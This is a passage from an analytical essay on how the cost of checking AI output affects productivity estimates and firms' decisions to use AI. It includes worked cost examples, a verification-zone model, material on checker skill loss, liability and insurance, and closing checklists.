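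With an elasticity of 0.5, the estimates are between 0.7 and 0.9 percentage points a year before the correction for failures. After the correction, they are 0.8 points for the chat app and 0.6 for the programming interface. With an elasticity of 1.5, where workers can easily specialise in whatever AI does best, the estimates are between 2.2 and 2.6 points before the correction.

In the formula used here, an elasticity of 0.5 amounts to adding up the hours needed for the same mix of work. Suppose a person spends 20 hours a week drafting and 20 on everything else, and AI makes drafting five times faster. The same week's work now takes 24 hours, so they are 1.67 times as productive. With an elasticity of 1, the formula gives 2.24. Estimates of net time saved measure how much sooner the same work gets done, so the figures of 0.8 and 0.6 are the closest match.

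Those figures still leave out checking outside the chat. The formula treats reviewing a colleague's work as taking as long as before, but AI can increase the amount of work to review. Counting this extra review would lower the estimates further.

The choice of which tasks to count affects the total even more than these corrections do. Appel and colleagues included only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations, a cut-off they chose because it reproduced the earlier 1.8 points. Including every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given about 5 points a year. Because the total depends so heavily on the cut-off, the estimates are more useful for showing how far each correction moves it than for predicting growth.

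For a later report, published in June 2026, Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users, 86% of whom said AI had made them faster. The survey did not estimate hours saved after checking, and the report did not update the economy-wide figure. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers.

### Will checking keep AI below the computer revolution?

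Carl Benedikt Frey argues in Social Europe that AI will add less to productivity growth than computers did, because people have to check its output. One difference between the technologies supports this. A company can test a payroll program thoroughly and then run it every month with little further checking. An AI tool that summarises one contract correctly may get the next one wrong, so someone has to check each summary.

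Anthropic's figures allow a rough test of Frey's claim. According to Appel and colleagues, an extra 1.0 percentage point a year would return US productivity growth to the rates of the late 1990s and early 2000s, when businesses were adopting computers and the internet. Their estimates reach that level when corrected only for failures (1.0 and 1.2 points), but fall short when they also allow for tasks AI doesn't speed up (0.6 and 0.8 points), even before subtracting the time spent checking successes. On these figures, Frey could easily be right about the models of November 2025.

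One reply is that AI models make fewer errors each year, so their output needs less checking and repair. GDPval scores support this, as do Lijo's 140 AI-drafted briefs, which contained no mistakes. But someone still has to show that errors are rare in each kind of work, and people who sign court filings or prescriptions may have to check the output anyway. The reply is strongest for routine work where errors do little harm, which is a large part of office work.

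Another is that machines will take over the checking. Tests already check much of the code that AI writes, and Meta approves some changes without a human reviewer. In the GDPval arithmetic, halving review time would raise the speedup ceiling from 3.6 to 6.8. AI reviewers still miss many errors, so estimates have to weigh the time saved against the extra errors that get through.

The strongest objection to Frey's argument is that AI makes it worthwhile to do things nobody did before. In Anthropic's June survey, 82% of respondents said AI had improved the scope of their work. Estimates of time saved handle new work badly because there is no unaided time to compare it with.

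Checking still limits the gain from new work. A market analysis might take 404 minutes by hand but be worth only 200 minutes of somebody's time to a small firm, so the firm wouldn't do it without AI. If drafting and reviewing it with AI takes 114 minutes and the draft is usable, the firm gains the equivalent of 86 minutes. Counting the full 290 minutes saved compared with doing it by hand would overstate the benefit more than threefold. If the analysis were worth less than 114 minutes, the firm would be better off not doing it, however quickly the AI wrote the draft.

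Frey's argument is a good reason to expect less growth than the task speedups imply. It does not show that growth has to stay below its level in the computer years, because the time spent checking can fall and the amount of useful work can rise.

### What firms and national statistics record

Measured changes in whole jobs are smaller than the speedups on single tasks. In the trial of Microsoft's Copilot, workers with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, about 3% of a 40-hour week. If all US workers saved as much and used the time as productively as the rest of their week, productivity would rise once by about 3%, or 0.3 percentage points a year if spread over ten years. Measured by time spent reading emails, the saving was 12 minutes a week, or 0.05 points a year. Newer tools do more than that version of Copilot did. But workers who save an hour on one task may spend it on something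 less valuable, which would explain why a Danish study found no measurable effect of chatbots on hours or earnings.

Software firms show larger changes. At the company that told its engineers to double their output, AI raised pull requests per developer by at least about 50%. Hulten's theorem also applies roughly to a single firm. If developers earned 40% of a firm's wages and their output rose by 46%, the firm's productivity would rise by about 15%, provided that each additional change was worth as much as the earlier ones and nobody else had to do more work. Both conditions are doubtful, because releases on GitHub grew far less than code did, and the company's reviewers had twice as many changes to look at.

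Firms are using AI more. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that business users sent three times as many requests to its large reasoning models in December as seven months earlier. Usage grew faster where the models had improved more on GDPval, which suggests that people respond to better output. But requests are an input, and someone who needs three drafts because the first two were wrong adds three of them to the count. Asking an AI to check its own work also adds requests.

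National productivity statistics avoid some of these problems. Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked, so the hours a colleague spends repairing a bad report reduce the measured gain, even if the report's author never hears about the repair. The statistics also count time people spend at work checking AI output outside the chat.

The figures that Anthropic cites show no obvious productivity boom up to late 2025. US labour productivity growth averaged 2.1% a year from 1947 and 1.8% a year from 2019, and the five-year average had fallen from almost 3% in the 1960s to about 1.5%. AI could still have had a modest effect, because we could not use these averages to distinguish a gain of 0.3 percentage points in a year from a change in the mix of industries or an ordinary recovery in demand. The largest gains from earlier technologies also came after firms had reorganised their work,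 so a slow start would not show that the eventual effect will be small.

Even if this statistic clearly rose, it would miss part of the verification burden. It covers nonfarm businesses but not government, so it excludes the hours a judge's staff spend looking for cases that don't exist. It also excludes unpaid time, such as the evening a patient spends checking whether a doctor's AI-drafted reply is right.

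## Deciding where AI is worth using

Whether a manager should use an AI tool for a particular task depends on what the task costs with and without the tool, including the cost of errors that get through either way. Managers cannot work this out from economy-wide estimates.

### The rule

An AI tool is worth using for a task when:

generation + checking + repair + expected escaped errors < unaided work + expected unaided errors

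The expected cost of errors is the share of finished work that contains an error, multiplied by the average cost of an error to everyone it affects.

The rule works better in money than in minutes, because the person who checks may earn more than the person who used to do the work. Replacing an hour of a junior's time with half an hour of a senior's saves 30 minutes but costs more if the senior earns over twice as much per hour.

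An organisation can send out AI drafts unchecked, check them first, or do the work by hand. Each option is cheapest in one of the following examples, which use invented prices and error rates.

**Routine meeting notes are worth drafting with AI and sending unchecked.** An assistant who earns $30 an hour takes 30 minutes to write up a routine meeting, which costs $15. An error wastes $20 of somebody's time, and 4% of the notes contain one, so the average total is $15.80. With AI, the assistant spends 2 minutes ($1) getting a draft, and the computing costs 10 cents. If 5% of drafts contain an error, sending them unchecked costs an average of $2.10 each. An 8-minute check that catches 80% of the errors would raise the average to $5.34, assuming each repair costs $1.

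For the one-page brief, using AI with checking costs the least. The analyst earns $60 an hour, or $1 a minute. Writing the brief by hand costs $90, and if 2% of handwritten briefs contain an error that costs $600, the average total is $102. An AI draft costs $6, and 10% of drafts contain such an error. By the earlier calculation, the average total is $66 without checking and $24 with a 12-minute check that catches 91% of the errors.

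AI is not worth using for the building repair estimates in this example. A junior surveyor who earns $60 an hour takes 90 minutes to make an estimate. A wrong estimate costs $2,000, and 4% are wrong, so the average cost per estimate is $170, including labor. An AI draft takes 5 minutes of the junior's time, but 20% of drafts are wrong, so using them unchecked costs an average of $405 each. Only a senior surveyor, who earns $180 an hour, can spot the errors. A 40-minute check catches 80% of them, and the senior takes another 30 minutes to correct each one caught. With checking and corrections, the average cost is $219. This process takes about 50 minutes instead of 90 and leaves the same 4% of estimates wrong, but it costs $49 more per estimate.

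A check is worth its cost when:

share of drafts in which it finds an error × (cost of an escaped error − cost of a repair) > cost of the check

For the meeting notes, the left side is 4% × $19, or 76 cents, and the check costs $4. The table shows how much one number has to change, with the others unchanged, before a different option becomes cheapest.

| Task and cheapest option | Share of drafts with an error | Cost of an escaped error | Time to check |
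|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes: AI unchecked | Above 26%, check | Above $101, check | Below 1.5 minutes, check |
| Brief: AI with checking | Below 2.2%, don't check | Below $142, don't check | Above 54 minutes, don't check |
| Repair estimate: by hand | Below 9.5%, use AI and check; below 7.9%, don't check | Below $531, use AI unchecked | Below 24 minutes, use AI and check |

The 2.2% applies to the full 12-minute check. A shorter check would still be worthwhile down to the checking threshold of 0.85%. If a client insists on a check, the brief is cheaper with AI as long as the check takes less than about 90 minutes.

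For the repair estimate, checked AI drafts would not become worthwhile if errors were more expensive, because 4% of estimates are wrong with either method. A cheaper checker would make them worthwhile. If the junior surveyor could check and correct the drafts equally well, the AI route would cost $130, less than working by hand.

The table also shows how precisely an organisation needs to know the error rate. For the meeting notes, it only has to establish that the rate is below 26%, and ten audited drafts without an error would be enough.

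### Cases the rule gets wrong

If nobody would have done the work by hand, as with the market analysis described earlier, the right side of the rule should be the value of the result. A team that values meeting notes at $1 should not pay $2.10 for them.

AI can also be worth using where it makes work slower. The junior surveyor could write the estimate by hand and then have an AI tool look for mistakes. If reading the AI's comments takes 10 minutes and catches half of the errors, the total cost falls from $170 to about $141. This is the cheapest option, and a manager who considers AI only for drafting would miss it.

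Averages can mislead when an error is rare but ruinous. Suppose a tool saves $50 per task, but one task in 100,000 goes so badly wrong that it costs $4 million. The expected loss is $40 per task, so the rule favours the tool by $10. A firm that does 10,000 of these tasks a year would gain $100,000 a year on average, but would have about a 10% chance each year of a $4 million loss. If that loss would bankrupt the firm, the gain isn't worth the risk. An audit can't settle whether the error is rare enough, because showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tasks without such an error. It is more practical to limit the possible damage, for example by capping the payments that an AI tool can approve.

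The rule also values a checker's time at their wage, which is too low if they have no time to spare. Bhati observes that companies often budget for AI licences before budgeting for the capacity to check the output. A firm with limited review capacity should start with the tasks that save the most per minute of checking. Suppose one task saves $60 and takes a senior 20 minutes to check, while another saves $100 and takes 50. In two hours, the senior can check six of the first kind, saving $360, or two of the second, saving $200.

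Finally, the person who decides whether to use AI may not bear the full cost of errors. Suppose that clients bear 90% of the $2,000 loss from a wrong repair estimate. An estimate by hand costs the firm $98 and an unchecked AI draft costs it $45, a saving of $53. For the firm and its clients together, the AI draft costs $235 more than the estimate by hand.

### Why firms may skip worthwhile checks

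Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around this conflict. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people. They argue that the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce human expertise:

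cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

A compiler reports a programming error in milliseconds, but a bad investment can take years to fail, and an expert who vouched for it is responsible throughout. Experience makes checking less expensive because it helps the expert predict the outcome. But if experts' wages rise faster than their experience, checking becomes more expensive even as it gets quicker.

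A task is cheap to automate if AI can do it for less than a person's wage. Checking is affordable if it costs less than the verification budget, the most anyone will pay for it. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones.

| | Checking is affordable | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

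The brief belongs in the safe industrial zone and the repair estimate in the runaway risk zone. Cheaper computing moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, including tasks that nobody can afford to check. The zones do not show how much harm an unchecked error does. If the verification budget is set at what a check is worth, the meeting notes also fall in the runaway risk zone, even though sending them unchecked is the right decision.

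Firms in the model weigh the cost of checking against the share of the harm they expect to pay for. If they pay for none of it, they spend as little as possible on checking and leave customers and the public with the losses. Competition makes this worse, because careful checking also creates tools and knowledge that rivals can use, and buyers won't pay more for checked work if they can't tell it from unchecked work. Catalini and colleagues warn of a "hollow economy" in which measured output soars but much of it has little real use.

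The paper contains no estimate of how much work is in each zone. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, enjoyed its ideas but wondered whether parts of it were "theory slop", with economic theory included mostly for show. The paper's acknowledgements list four AI models. But the argument about incentives doesn't depend on the elaborate mathematics, since simple arithmetic shows that the surveyor's firm faces the same temptation.

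The blog post *Theory Slop*, which was drafted with AI help, objects that lawyers, doctors and engineers sign for their work, so skipping checks would end their careers. Catalini and colleagues partly agree, because they expect firms to hire expert checkers where failure has serious consequences, as in healthcare and finance. The hundreds of lawyers caught with invented citations show that signing does not deter everyone from skipping checks. The theory applies best to work that nobody signs for, or to work whose harm is spread among people unlikely to trace it to its source.

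### Can machines take over the checking?

*Theory Slop* also asks why an AI system with human-level judgement would need people to check its work. The answer matters because the runaway risk zone grows only if the cost of checking falls more slowly than the cost of automation.

In some fields, machines can now do the checking. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one researcher with consumer AI subscriptions spent five weeks directing a group of AI agents, which produced application code, a verified compiler and a processor design that was sent for manufacture. A proof checker, rather than a person, reviewed the proofs, and the project's log records more than 250 mistakes caught and no incorrect proof accepted. The researcher focused on deciding what to prove and what to build.

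Catalini and colleagues would classify most of that checking as execution. In their model, a check that a machine can measure, such as running a test on code, no longer counts as verification. Human checking is therefore scarce partly by definition. Examples of automated checking can't refute the theory, but they can show how quickly the human share is shrinking, which the paper does not measure.

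The price of computing is unlikely to be the obstacle. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) found that running a coding agent with an AI checking every step cost between 2.1 and 3.9 times as much as running it unchecked. If an unchecked run costs $2, the checks add at most about $6, the cost of six minutes of an analyst's time.

The quality of the checking is a bigger problem. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI reviewers create false confidence because they share the blind spots of the AI they review. They assume this effect is large but don't measure it. In the experiments described earlier, AI reviewers missed many errors, but different models' blind spots only partly overlapped.

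Better AI checkers are a research goal in mathematics too. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), verification "has become the expensive step", and a system that generates many claims but has a weak checker accumulates false ones. The paper recommends devoting more computing to a checker that rejects as many wrong solutions as possible while rarely rejecting correct ones.

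When someone can specify exactly what a correct answer is, as with proofs and well-tested code, the effort of checking falls about as quickly as the effort of producing the work. For a fair summary or a sound repair estimate, it is reasonable for now to assume that people will remain the bottleneck, though this could change.

### Who will check in ten years?

Catalini and colleagues share Gan's concern that automation will reduce the future supply of checkers by taking the routine tasks on which juniors used to learn. In the simple version of the model, the stock of experience settles at:

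experience = hours of practice per year ÷ share of experience lost per year

With 1,000 hours of practice a year and a 10% annual loss, experience settles at 10,000 hours. Halving the practice halves the experience and, at the same wage, doubles the cost of checking. Experts also speed up their own replacement, because their corrections become training data. Catalini and colleagues suggest that simulated practice could replace the lost work, but note that a task that can be simulated perfectly can also be automated.

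There is some evidence that firms are hiring fewer juniors. Gan cites payroll data in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers after late 2022. Another study found a 9% relative fall in junior employment at firms that were hiring people to integrate generative AI. But a third study found that accounting for remote work sharply reduced the apparent effect of AI on hiring, and Gan's own test for an effect on young workers did not detect one.

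A shortage of checkers would take years to appear. In Gan's model, which is still untested, the number of senior staff doesn't change until the smaller groups of trainees reach senior level. If 3.3% of seniors leave each year and the intake of trainees has halved, the number of seniors then falls by about 14% over ten years.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, show how existing human checkers could lose their skills too. In their numerical example, an organisation with a weak automated checking tool catches 86.8% of errors while the tool works and 75.0% when it first fails. An organisation with the best tool catches 99.3% while the tool works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because staff no longer get routine practice. Keeping staff skilled enough to catch half of the errors in an outage adds about 15% to that organisation's costs.

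These figures come from a model, but some industries already pay for this kind of reserve. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and an airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings every 90 days. An organisation that depends on human checkers should include the cost of practice without AI when it decides whether a tool is worth using.

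### Liability, insurance and audits

Liability makes the firm pay for more of the harm. With the repair estimate, an unchecked AI draft is cheaper for the firm than working by hand only if the firm expects to pay less than about 27% of the $2,000 loss. A rule that makes the firm pay in full removes the incentive to skip checking only if enough clients notice the errors and claim. If one client in five claims, the firm expects to pay 20% of the loss and still has a reason to skip the check.

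Under new EU rules, software, including AI, counts as a product from 9 December 2026, and its maker is liable for damage even without being at fault, Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Days before that deadline, Austria and other member states still had to pass their national laws. The rules let consumers claim compensation, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, so they give little help to a company that loses money because of a consultant's AI-written report. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, and its lawmakers are split over whether to bring such rules back, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

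Insurance replaces a rare large loss with a regular premium. An insurer might charge $60 per task to cover the $4 million disaster, because it needs a margin above the expected loss of $40. The tool that saved $50 per task would then lose $10 per task. Insurance can also weaken the incentive to check, unless the premium depends on how well the firm checks. Harbor, a start-up, plans to monitor a company's AI agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

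Firms can't assume that their existing insurance covers AI errors. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that ordinary liability policies used to cover AI losses because they didn't exclude them. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policies introduced an optional exclusion for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. Insurers worry that one fault can cause thousands of identical claims, as when a badly adjusted AI camera approves an entire defective production run. They also have little data on past losses to use in setting prices. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that similar exclusions are spreading to professional liability policies, which cover mistakes in services such as consulting. A firm with such an exclusion has to count the whole excluded loss as its own.

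Audits cost money too, but a firm can spread the cost over many tasks. The audit of 352 briefs described earlier takes 176 hours, or $10,560 at the analyst's wage. If it shows that a better model makes an error in only 0.5% of briefs, skipping the 12-minute check saves about $9 per brief, and the audit pays for itself after about 1,100 briefs. A firm that writes only 200 briefs a year is better off checking each one. Audit results can also give insurers the loss data they lack and clients a reason to pay more for checked work.

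### A checklist

For a claim about productivity:

1. What did the researchers time, and did the clock stop before or after checking, repair and review by others?
2. Did they compare AI users with similar people who did the same work unaided, or did somebody estimate the saving?
3. Did anyone look for errors in the finished work of both groups, without knowing who had used AI?
4. Were the tasks typical, and could people leave some of them out?
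5. Which AI model did people use, and how much have newer ones improved on this task?
6. Does the publisher sell the tool, or a remedy for its errors?

For a proposal to use AI:

1. What would each kind of task cost by hand, with unchecked AI, with checked AI, and by hand with an AI reviewer? Use money, and include errors in all four.
2. Do the error rates come from an audit of the organisation's own work with the current model?
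3. If nobody does this work now, what is the result worth?
4. What is the worst plausible error, could it happen many times at once, and could the organisation survive it?
5. Who pays for errors, and does the estimate include the losses of clients, colleagues and the public?
6. Who will check, what do they earn, and do they have enough time?
7. Does the organisation's insurance cover AI errors?
8. How will the checkers keep their skills, and where will their successors learn?
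9. Which number would reverse the decision if it changed, and who will measure it again when the model changes?
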